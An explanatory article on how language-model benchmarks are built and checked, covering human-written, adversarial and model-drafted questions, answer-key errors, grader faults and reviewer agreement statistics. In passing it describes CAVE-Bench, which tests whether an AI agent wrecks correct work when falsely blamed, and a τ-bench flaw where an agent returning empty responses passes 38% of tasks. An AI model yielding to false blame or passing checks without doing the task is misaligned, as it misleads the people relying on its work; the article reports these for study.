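# How People and Models Build Language Model Benchmarks Together, and the Quality Problems That Follow

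## What an evaluation instance is and who makes it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, range from school arithmetic to professional projects that take an expert weeks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark by its test data, a metric that turns performance into a score, and the task or capability that the data and metric together represent. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

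An instance is a single test item. It has a prompt, a reference answer (also called the answer key or the ground truth), a rule for grading responses against that answer, and sometimes supporting material such as a document or a folder of code. Where many different responses could be good, a rubric replaces the single answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or another model uses to score the response. Some benchmarks also supply a worked solution. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-written question set Humanity's Last Exam, checks the problem, the reasoning and the final answer separately, because any one of them can be wrong even if the others are correct.

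*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused older benchmarks in 42.6%, drew on human exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and generated items with language models in 31.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because most benchmarks mix sources. The review excludes benchmarks that companies built but did not publish at a conference, and all benchmarks since 2024.

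### One question from specification to audit

A team that wants to measure "calendar reasoning" must start with specification, which means deciding whether that includes leap years, time zones or the Islamic calendar, and how many questions of each kind to write. If nobody decides this, the team may end up with whatever questions were easiest to write. A model can help with specification. For *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early reading, a model-driven pipeline analyses source documents and lists the testable facts before it drafts anything. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a model a larger role in specifying CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks that test whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) damages correct work when someone falsely blames it. A model wrote the outline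 of every task, and people approved each outline before construction began.

Then somebody drafts. Our writer produces this:

> A guest arrives at a hotel on 28 February and leaves on 3 March. How many days does the guest stay?

The writer enters 3 as the reference answer. A model could have produced the same text, along with fifty variations, for people to accept, edit or reject. Either way, the draft has two faults. "Days" might mean nights or calendar dates, and the answer changes in a leap year, which adds 29 February.

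Refinement means repairing such drafts. A colleague or a model may point out the faults. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), whose tasks come from professionals' own work, a review agent checks each draft for leaked answers and for rubric criteria that nobody could verify, and the writers revise until the draft passes. Edits can also introduce errors. Our writer now asks how many *nights* the guest stays and sets both dates in 2100. That makes the question harder, because 2100 is not a leap year (century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400). The right answer is still 3, but the writer has forgotten the century rule and changes the key to 4.

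To find hard questions, many teams then apply model screening, keeping a question only if one or more in-loop models (models used during construction) fail to answer it correctly. People choose the models and the number of attempts. If the key had been right, a strong model's answer of 3 would have matched it, and the team would have discarded the question as too easy. Because the key is wrong, the same answer counts as a failure and the team keeps the question. Model screening can therefore raise the share of bad questions.

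Labelling can catch this. Annotators answer the question without seeing the key, and if most of them write 3, the team has reason to recheck the key. A model may answer alongside them, or propose a label for them to correct. These checks help only if the writer, the annotators and the model make reasonably independent mistakes. Three annotators who share the writer's belief about 2100 will confirm the wrong key, and an annotator who sees a model's proposal first may accept it.

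A reviewer then decides whether the instance is good enough. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which turns experts' past projects into tests for agents, uses a first screening, an engineers' review with a trial run of the task, and a final check overseen by an expert committee. *Continual Learning Exam* has two randomly chosen people review each task. For CAVE-Bench, a fresh session of the model that had built the tasks repeated the human reviewers' checks. This could catch slips, but the new session may well have the same blind spots as the one that built the tasks. A reviewer who sees only the finished text also has trouble telling at which stage a fault arose. This is one reason *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* keeps its stages separate and traceable.

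When the team releases the benchmark, it publishes the questions and the grading code, but it may hold some questions back to keep them out of models' training data. From then on, a program or a model usually grades the responses, and a fault in the grading code can affect every score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, advises testers to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

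*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark lifecycle that continues through maintenance to retirement. At some point in that lifecycle, an outsider may carry out an audit, a search for defects in the finished set. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. They first checked whether the question was well posed and whether the reference solution was correct. If either check failed, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise, they checked the model's answer themselves and recorded either a model error or a grader error.

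Models help in such audits by narrowing down which questions to check. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was marked wrong on in every attempt. This saves a great deal of expert time, but the audit will tend to miss defects that make a model look better than it is.

### The defects

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls an item bad when it systematically breaks the intended logic of the measurement. The hotel question can break that logic in at least seven ways.

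| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key for the year 2100 is 4. |
| Ambiguous prompt | "How many days" could mean three nights or four dates. |
| Missing condition | The prompt gives no year, so February may have 28 or 29 days. |
| Cue | In a multiple-choice version, the right option is always the longest. |
| Grader that rejects correct answers | The key is "3", and the program marks "three nights" wrong. |
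| Grader that accepts wrong answers | The program looks for a "3" anywhere, and passes "4 nights, leaving on 3 March". |
| Unrepresentative selection | Nine in ten "calendar reasoning" questions are about hotel stays. |

A cue, also called an annotation artifact, is any pattern in the text that lets a model reach the keyed answer without doing the task. Deciding whether a missing condition is an error takes some judgement, since no question spells out everything. Ansari and colleagues count it as an error only when the answer depends on the condition and a reader could not infer it unambiguously from the question.

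Errors like those in the grader examples occur in real benchmarks. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the automatic grader gave it zero even though this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix faults in real software and succeeds if its fix passes a set of tests. Some of those test sets missed important cases, so wrong fixes passed.

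Rubrics can also be flawed. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists criteria that are subjective ("explains clearly", with no standard of clarity), criteria that require something the prompt didn't ask for, and criteria that combine several requirements. A rubric can also omit a requirement, or give credit for padding that doesn't make a response more correct.

These faults push scores in different directions. Cues and lenient graders raise scores, while strict graders lower them. Wrong keys also lower the score of a model that answers correctly, but they reward one that makes the same mistake as the key. For example, a model that answers that 2100 is a leap year gets full marks under our writer's key. Because these effects can offset each other, a benchmark can have several kinds of defect and still report a plausible-looking average.

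This matters because people rely on the scores. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the grading was corrected and flawed questions were removed, although the second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. Anyone who cited the first score as evidence that models struggle with physics was relying partly on flawed questions. Regulators face the same problem where the EU's AI Act has them use benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risks.

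### Correct instances and valid sets

An instance is correct if its prompt is clear, its answer key is right, and its grading is fair. Whether the whole set measures what it is named for is a separate question, which researchers call construct validity. Six of the seven defects can occur within a single instance. The seventh, unrepresentative selection, is a property of the set, so checking questions one at a time will not find it.

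Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from AIME problems might have a correct answer key and still not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on this kind of sampling, taking all their items from whatever datasets were readily available.

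A benchmark's validity depends as much on the ability it is said to measure as on the questions it contains. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but are more doubtful when people take results on the same questions as evidence of "logical reasoning".

Some flaws can be attributed to either the task or the grader. One part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks the end state, and for these requests the correct result is that nothing has changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They class this mainly as a failure of task validity, their term for the requirement that an agent should be able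 to succeed only if it has the ability under test. Here an agent could succeed without knowing any ticketing rules, though one could also call the grader too lenient.

### How much agreement between reviewers is worth

Builders often cite the rate at which two reviewers agreed as evidence that their instances are good, but the raw percentage can be very misleading. If two reviewers each approve 95% of instances at random, without reading them, they will still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

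Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The two random approvers agree 90.5% of the time but have a kappa of about 0.

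CAVE-Bench makes a useful worked example. Its two human reviewers agreed on 340 of 365 decisions about whether to release a task, which is 93.2%, and yet Mao and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.64. Writing p for expected agreement:

0.64 = (0.932 − p) / (1 − p)

0.64 − 0.64p = 0.932 − p

0.36p = 0.292

p ≈ 0.81

So chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement, and the reviewers covered a little under two-thirds of the distance from there to 100%.

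The same figures allow a rough reconstruction of the reviewers' decisions. If both approved tasks at the same rate q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81, so q is about 89%. Each reviewer then approved about 326 tasks and rejected about 39. Since they disagreed on 25, they must have both rejected about 26. (Unequal approval rates would barely change these numbers.) About 51 tasks were therefore rejected by at least one reviewer, and the two agreed on only about half of those. The 93.2% agreement comes mostly from the roughly 314 tasks that both approved. The team revised the disputed tasks and checked them again jointly, so the kappa describes the first round of review, not the released set.

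Kappa can also mislead when nearly all ratings fall into one category, because expected agreement is then close to observed agreement and a few ratings can change the result substantially. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on a scale where raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains the same effect with two categories. A low kappa on a lopsided set may therefore be weak evidence about the reviewers, so it is sensible to ask how many items both approved, how many both rejected, and how many they split on.

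Neither number measures correctness. Two reviewers who both believe that 2100 is a leap year will agree perfectly that the guest stays four nights.

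## Instances written by people and screened against models

The questions people write depend on their instructions and pay as well as their knowledge. Benchmark builders usually describe the instructions and pay in the paper introducing the benchmark, and they often report how many questions remained after each stage. Screening against models came fairly late. In the first large crowdsourced sets, workers wrote in response to a prompt and never saw a model's answer.

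### Writing to a prompt

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the first sentence makes the second one true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the second sentences. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false caption for "Two dogs are running through a field".

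With this method, the writer starts from a label and writes text to fit it. The label therefore reflects what the writer intended, and someone else has to check whether the text matches. For about 10% of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers each chose a label, and the final label needed at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's. The majority chose a different label from the writer's in 6.8% of these pairs, and another 2% had no majority.

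The workers also saved effort. Most of the new captions were around seven words long, about as short as they could be and still be clear. A few workers reused one sentence for many photos, which the team's guidance prohibited. In an early batch of checking, some workers guessed labels at random, so the team restricted the job to about 30 trusted people. Short, reusable sentences make sense for workers paid by the task, and researchers later found that writers' habits had left cues in the text.

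*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles, written by workers who were paid by the hour. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the paragraph the worker was shown. The instructions told workers to spend about four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions, at $9 an hour, which comes to about 12 cents a question for a worker who wrote all five. The quickest way to write a reading question is to copy a sentence and remove a word, so the team disabled copy and paste and reminded workers at every paragraph to use their own words. The interface also encouraged hard questions, although the hourly rate was the same for easy ones.

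At least two other workers then answered each test question without seeing the first answer. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of them found no answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 192 questions themselves, and for 6.1% they either disagreed with the worker's answer or thought there was no unique answer.

### The adversarial loop

A few years later, the best models labelled more than 90% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, responded by paying workers to find sentences that a strong model would mislabel. The loop ran as follows:

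1. The worker receives a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
2. The worker writes a sentence that should have that label, given the passage.
3. The model labels the sentence, and the worker sees the probability it assigned to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round of the project and 10 times in later rounds. If the model chose a different label, the worker explains why it may have gone wrong.
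5. Two other people check the label. If they both agree with the writer, the team accepts the sentence as a genuine model error. If they split, a third person breaks the tie.
6. If two checkers agree on a different label, they overrule the writer, and the sentence can go only into the training data. If there is still no agreement, the team throws it out.

In one case, the passage defined a melee weapon as one for fighting at close quarters and contrasted it with ranged weapons, which work from further away. The writer, whose target label was contradiction, wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled this entailment. One checker agreed with the writer, another chose neutral, and a third settled the label as contradiction. The disagreement is understandable, because the passage contrasts the two kinds of weapon but doesn't quite rule out a melee weapon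 being good at a distance. Writers who are trying to fool a model tend to produce borderline cases like this one.

Checkers confirmed just over half of the apparent model errors. Across the project, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of the sentences, but other people confirmed a model error on only 9.52%. The share confirmed fell from about 62% in the first round to about 49% in the second and third, which used stronger models. Differences in the passages between rounds may explain some of this drop, but it is also what one would expect if a better model makes fewer real mistakes while writers keep making theirs at about the same rate.

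Nie and colleagues paid workers a standard rate, plus a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and whose label other people had confirmed, so a mislabelled sentence earned no bonus. To discourage workers from learning the quirks of a single model, they trained several versions from the second round on and picked one at random for each turn. They also reserved some workers for the test set, so that a model could not do well by learning those workers' style from the training data.

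The reported Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, is 0.68 to 0.72 depending on the round, similar to SNLI's 0.70. But the comparison favors the adversarial set, because its figure covers only development and test sentences that the checkers had confirmed, while SNLI's includes pairs on which no majority emerged.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into a public web platform and extended it to question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. Each task needs its own rule for deciding when the model is wrong. In question answering, the platform compares the words in the model's answer with those in the worker's and counts a large enough difference as a failure. Two differently worded answers can both be right, so other people still have to check. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts because it considered the judgements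 too complex for crowdworkers. For sentiment, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied text than those who wrote from scratch.

Screening examples against a model makes them more expensive to collect. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and checking one example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and close to $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, and they expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool. Each confirmed example in *Adversarial NLI* took a little over three minutes on average in the first round and nearly six in the second. Kiela and colleagues also accept that the method may produce text that is unnatural or depends too heavily on the model used for screening. Controlled experiments have since tested some of these concerns.

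### GPQA

Crowdworkers can write and check sentences about photos, but not questions about quantum mechanics. For GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject. They screened the questions against people instead of models.

A writer drafts a question with four options and an explanation of the answer. An expert in the same field answers it without seeing the key, then reads the explanation and gives feedback. The writer revises the question, and a second expert answers the new version. Finally, three skilled non-experts with similar training in a different field try it, so a chemistry question might go to a physicist. The non-experts may search the web freely but may not use a language model, and they spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average.

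The writer earns a base fee, plus bonuses when the experts answer correctly and when the non-experts answer incorrectly. Both expert and non-expert validators earn a bonus for answering correctly. If a writer makes a question harder by making it vague or marking the wrong answer as correct, the experts miss it too and the writer loses the bonus for their correct answers. The validators' bonus also gives the non-experts a reason to make a real effort. Without that effort, their wrong answers would be weak evidence that the question is difficult.

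Experts chose the answer in the key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Non-experts with only the web to help them scored 34%, against 25% for random guessing. The gap between the two groups is good evidence that most of the keys are right. The remaining 26% of expert answers are harder to interpret, because the expert may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or the question may have two defensible answers.

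GPQA's main set includes a question if at least one of the two experts agreed with the answer key and at least one of the three non-experts got it wrong. GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions, includes only those where both experts agreed with the key and at least two of the three non-experts were wrong. High expert accuracy on Diamond is therefore partly due to how the questions were selected.

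### Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) screened questions against models before human reviewers saw them. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied questions, each with an answer, a detailed solution, and the contributor's name and institution (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The questions had to be original, unambiguous and hard to find on the web.

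Before a question reached a reviewer, four of the leading models of 2024 tried to answer it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Two more versions of o1 also tried the questions without images. GPT-4o then compared the responses with the contributor's answer. About three-quarters of the questions in the final set call for an exact answer, and these reached a reviewer only if every model got them wrong.

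Multiple-choice questions needed a looser rule because a model can guess. Here all the models but one had to fail. To see how much this matters, suppose that six models guess independently among five options on a question that none of them understands. The chance that they all miss is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The chance that at most one of them hits the key is

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66%.

Without the allowance, luck alone would remove about three-quarters of such questions. Phan and colleagues also state the rule another way, saying that the models should do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions don't always agree. Random guessing scores 20% on a question with five options. If one of six models answers correctly, the average is 17%, which satisfies both versions. If one of four models answers a question with an image correctly, the average is 25%, which satisfies only the first.

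If a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning, the guidelines also encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding answer choices, so that the model would no longer get credit by luck. This is reasonable if the author has judged the reasoning correctly, but an author who misunderstands the problem may see sound reasoning as faulty. Changing questions this way also makes the process somewhat like the adversarial loop, because an author can keep adjusting a question until the models fail.

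The paper's later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | more than 70,000 | |
| Questions that stumped the models | about 13,000 | about 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | about 46% |
| Public set | 2,500 | about 42% |

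There were probably more attempts than distinct questions, since authors could change a question and try again. In the last step, the organisers rejected some questions and kept others in a private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public one. Scale AI, the data company that ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, announced 3,000 questions at the first public release. The organisers then removed questions with major errors and questions that a model could answer easily by searching the web.

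The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and its author revised it in response. In the second round, organisers and selected reviewers picked the best questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a question can stump a model without being good. They told reviewers to double-check that the model had really been wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer. They also warned that models often get a question right once someone fixes its mathematical formatting. Second-round reviewers had a low category for basic questions that models happened to get wrong and for artificially difficult ones, such as those with calculations that need a calculator.

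The review process was weakest at checking answers. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five. The first-round scale had six scores and an "unsure" option. The scores covered scope, difficulty and the need for revision, and only the "unsure" option referred to whether the answer was right, so a reviewer could recommend a difficult question without solving it.

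This limitation matters more after model screening, because screening keeps questions with wrong answer keys, like the hotel question, along with the hard ones. Five minutes may not be enough to tell them apart in a field like algebraic topology. The organisers acknowledged the limitation and, after the release, opened a bug bounty that paid people for reporting serious errors. Later audits, including the organisers' own, found a substantial number of disputed answers.

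HLE's contributors had good reasons to persist. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards went to questions that beat the models and impressed the reviewers. GPQA paid writers more when other experts independently reached the same answer, but HLE had no such bonus. A contributor who had made a mistake without noticing it might well take the failure of six models as a sign of a prizewinning question.

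The screening also let through some questions that the screening models later answered correctly. Both o1 and GPT-4o had been used to select the questions, yet they scored 8.0% and 2.7% on the finished set. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses. They chose not to filter again, and they warn that small differences between scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

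### Research mathematics: FrontierMath and Leipzig

A math problem with a checkable answer can take hours to solve but still be easy to guess. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) is a set of hundreds of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, with answers that a program can check, such as an exact integer or a matrix. Each problem had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer. A yes-or-no question fails this test, and a question with a ten-digit answer can pass only if no simple pattern leads to that number, so the reviewers also looked for shortcuts.

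Other mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. This review was more demanding than HLE's because reviewers had to verify answers to problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The benchmark's funding raises a different concern, because OpenAI, whose models it tests, commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI has access to all 300 problem statements and 250 of the solutions. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, withheld the other 50 solutions for a separate check.

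In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians took a more collaborative approach, screening their questions against much stronger models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 100 questions, most of which came from a three-day workshop in May. Contributors were unpaid. Each question needed a unique answer that was hard to guess, and its difficulty could not come from computation alone. The guidelines also ruled out tricks for beating a model, such as naming a variable π so that the model would take it for the number, or relying on an unpublished result.

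A contributor first entered a question and its answer. Two models checked the question against the guidelines, and then five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, tried to solve it without web search or code. If at most three of them succeeded, the contributor could finally write a full solution with references. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw this solution during submission. Its only purpose was to make the author work through the question carefully.

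In several cases, contributors discovered an error in their own construction while writing out their solutions, and corrected the answer. By then, the question had already passed screening with the wrong answer key. This could happen because the models' disagreement with the key counted in the question's favour before the author had written out the argument for that answer.

Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already passed. A model's clear argument for a different answer gives the author something specific to check, unlike a bare "incorrect". Under HLE's guidelines, authors also examined the models' reasoning, but mainly to deal with right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

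Another advantage of the looser threshold is that models can confirm some of the answer keys. On the first attempt, 59 of the 100 questions were answered correctly by at least one of the five models, so someone or something other than the question's author had reached the same answer. HLE's rule for exact-answer questions excluded this kind of confirmation. However, some of the Leipzig questions were easy for the best models from the start. GPT-5.5 solved 44 of them in a single run, and by September GPT-6 Astra solved 91 with web search and code available.

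Many questions caused models to time out or return an error during screening. The team reran these up to three times and then recorded the result as incorrect, so a question could look mathematically harder than it was because a model had run out of time. Stump and colleagues also had trouble following their own rule against guessing, because several questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers.

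### Yields and hidden defects

Benchmark builders' reports are good evidence of who wrote the questions, what the pay rewarded, and how many questions each stage removed. The most useful reports also show how often a check overturned an earlier judgement, as Nie and colleagues' report does for apparent model errors.

A team can count the defects that a check caught but not those it missed, so the count doesn't show how many bad questions remain in the released set. Neither does the share of questions that survive review. HLE's reviewers reduced about 13,000 questions to 6,000, but these figures don't reveal whether they removed mostly questions with wrong answers or mostly dull ones. If they removed mostly dull ones, the share of wrong answers might not have changed.

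To estimate how many errors got past review, someone has to work through a random sample of accepted questions again. Besiroglu and colleagues, who built FrontierMath, did this with a second round of the same kind of review. They found errors that needed correction in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate they considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the set with the help of AI and revised or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%), according to Stump and colleagues. The set had grown in the meantime, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors, but a rate eight times as high suggests that the first estimate was much too low.

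The Leipzig questions had a similar history on a smaller scale. After the workshop, a language model reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible problems. The authors then made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and removed 3 questions. Later test runs led them to correct 4 more answers, 3 of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given, even though they had written a full solution to each of those questions.

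## Instances drafted by models and reviewed by people

A model can also write the questions, with people choosing among them. A team gives the model seed material, such as a document, a set of older questions or a written specification, and the model generates more drafts than the team needs. A program or another model removes obvious failures, such as duplicates and tasks whose code doesn't run. People then accept, edit or reject each remaining draft, and a second person often checks a sample of those decisions. A model could write fifty variations on the hotel question in seconds, so most of the work is checking which ones have the correct answer key.

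### WANLI and the first model-written evaluations

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had a model draft examples and people review them for the same task as SNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that crowdworkers are good at writing correct examples but fall back on a few patterns when they have to write many. A model can imitate a pattern from a handful of examples, even if it can't reliably do the task itself.

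The team first trained a model on MultiNLI, an older set of sentence pairs, and looked for the pairs on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. They put each of these pairs in a prompt with four similar pairs that had the same label, and GPT-3 wrote five new pairs in the same pattern. For example, from a seed pair that matched a 5 percent chance that a part is free of defects with a 95 percent chance of a defect, GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied". A program then removed copies and fragments, and kept the half of the new pairs on which the trained model's predictions had varied most. Two crowdworkers read each remaining pair and either labelled it, with or without editing the text, or discarded it.

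The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, of which 107,885 (90.9%) remained after review. Only 3.5% of the remaining pairs contain an edit, partly because an edit counted only if both workers had made one, and partly because the team asked for minimal changes. In pilots, workers who rewrote freely had reintroduced cues known from older datasets.

People had to label the new pairs because GPT-3 didn't always follow the pattern. The seed pairs were evenly divided among the three labels, but workers labelled only about 15% of the new pairs as contradictions. If the team had given each new pair the label of its seed, many labels would have been wrong.

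The workers also disagreed on some labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 on pairs that both left unedited, and when they chose different labels for such a pair, the team picked one at random. In one pair, violent crime had dropped "by almost half" in the first sentence and had not dropped by half in the second, which one worker labeled entailment and the other contradiction. Such disagreements matter more for WANLI's 5,000 test pairs than for the training data, which makes up most of the dataset, because a model can be marked wrong on a test pair for a defensible reading.

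Also in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a model to write questions for testing how models behave, and crowdworkers rated the results. A later Alignment Forum post, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, reported that some questions in the collection contained invented content, some answer choices hinted at the expected answer, and some questions or choices were missing. The human-written questions in the collection had problems too. Models also responded very differently to human-written and model-written questions in the same category, which suggests that the two kinds were not interchangeable.

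### What reviewers did with the drafts in 2026

By 2026, teams were using models to draft much harder material. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test of indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. People chose 3,200 comments and reconstructed the conversation around each one. Eight models drafted the questions, with two assigned to each comment. Each assigned model had to guess how a reader might misunderstand the comment and turn that into a question with five options. Seven annotators then reviewed 6,395 drafts. They kept 68.7% without substantial changes, repaired 5.4% and removed the remaining 26%.

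The repaired questions were the least reliable. People answered 90.8% of a random sample of the final set correctly, but only 64.1% of the 343 repaired questions, and agreement between the two people answering fell from a kappa of about 0.85 to 0.53. All eight models scored below 40% on the repaired questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that editing removed superficial cues, which may well be part of the reason. But some repairs changed the answer key, and other models may have made the same mistake as the model that wrote the question. Some corrected keys may also still be disputable, given how often people disagreed with them.

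Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, could check much of their material with a program. Their ToolBench-X benchmark tests whether agents can finish a task when their software tools are unreliable. A model writes the task and the tools. The builders then introduce a fault, such as a service that times out or two sources with conflicting information, but leave at least one route to the right answer. A program runs that route to confirm it works, and people check whether the request is clear and has a single answer.

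Reviewers left 79.7% of 1,250 candidates unchanged and revised 5.8%. Another 3.0% had to be generated again, and the team removed the remaining 11.5%. The five reviewers, who all had PhDs or were studying for one, spent 800 hours on this. That is about 38 minutes per candidate, compared with the three to five minutes that Humanity's Last Exam planned for.

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate knowing a rule from being able to apply it. GPT-5.5 listed the facts behind an existing Korean exam question, then wrote a new question that needed the same facts but made them harder to apply. Reviewers first judged the draft without seeing the list, mainly for readability and other surface qualities. They then saw the list and judged whether its facts were enough to answer the question and whether the question required the intended kind of application. This order is sensible because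 a reviewer who already knows which rule the question is about may not notice that the question is hard to follow.

Reviewers passed 252 of 301 drafts on first review and returned the other 49 to GPT-5.5 with their reasons. GPT-5.5 repaired 35 of these to the reviewers' satisfaction, and the team discarded the remaining 14. Eight of the discarded drafts failed because the repair had introduced a new fault, so a repaired draft needs a full second review.

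For *MoveBench*, a benchmark on fitness and health coaching (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, and a model then checked whether each one was clear, safe and correctly answered. The system automatically rejected any question this model rated as moderate or high risk. Experts reviewed only the remaining questions, which they could approve, revise or reject.

This saves expert time, but experts can't restore a good question that the model has wrongly rejected. A model that checks answer keys will also tend to reject questions that it would have got wrong itself. The filter may therefore leave the easy questions, which is the opposite of what model screening does. That would fit the perfect scores that all 15 models tested got on the multiple-choice questions with a single right option, though those questions may have been easy from the start.

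Human review can also vary within a benchmark. For *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) expanded 150 expert-written questions about company finances and share prices into a set of 1,400. A person screened the larger set only for "catastrophic failures", while an expert reviewed every question in a core set of 400, which the team used for its main comparison of models.

### Why a rejection rate is not a quality score

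It is tempting to read these figures as a ranking of how well models write questions. One problem is that they are shares of different things:

| Benchmark | Drafts that passed automatic filtering | Drafts people reviewed | Kept as written | Repaired or regenerated | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI, by Liu and colleagues | about half | 118,724 | 87.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| Chinese comments, by Hong and colleagues | no filter | 6,395 | 68.7% | 5.4% | 26.0% |
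| ToolBench-X, by Tian and colleagues | 48% | 1,250 | 79.7% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| KLEAR, by Kim and colleagues | 32% | 301 | 83.7% | 11.6% | 4.7% |

The final ToolBench-X set is 88.5% as large as the pool people reviewed, but only 42% as large as the set of 2,610 items the model first produced. Some of the early losses came from a limit on the number of tasks per subtopic, not from faults. Only 15% of KLEAR's drafts passed its automatic checks as first written, and 32% passed after one round of revision. One of these checks was a form of model screening that rejected any draft a weaker model answered correctly. KLEAR's reviewers therefore saw drafts that had been filtered much more heavily than those the annotators of the Chinese comments saw.

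The rejection rate depends on both the quality of the drafts and the accuracy of the reviewers. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are defective. The reviewers reject 180 of the defective drafts and 40 good ones, for a rejection rate of 22%. The released set has 780 questions, of which 20 (2.6%) are defective.

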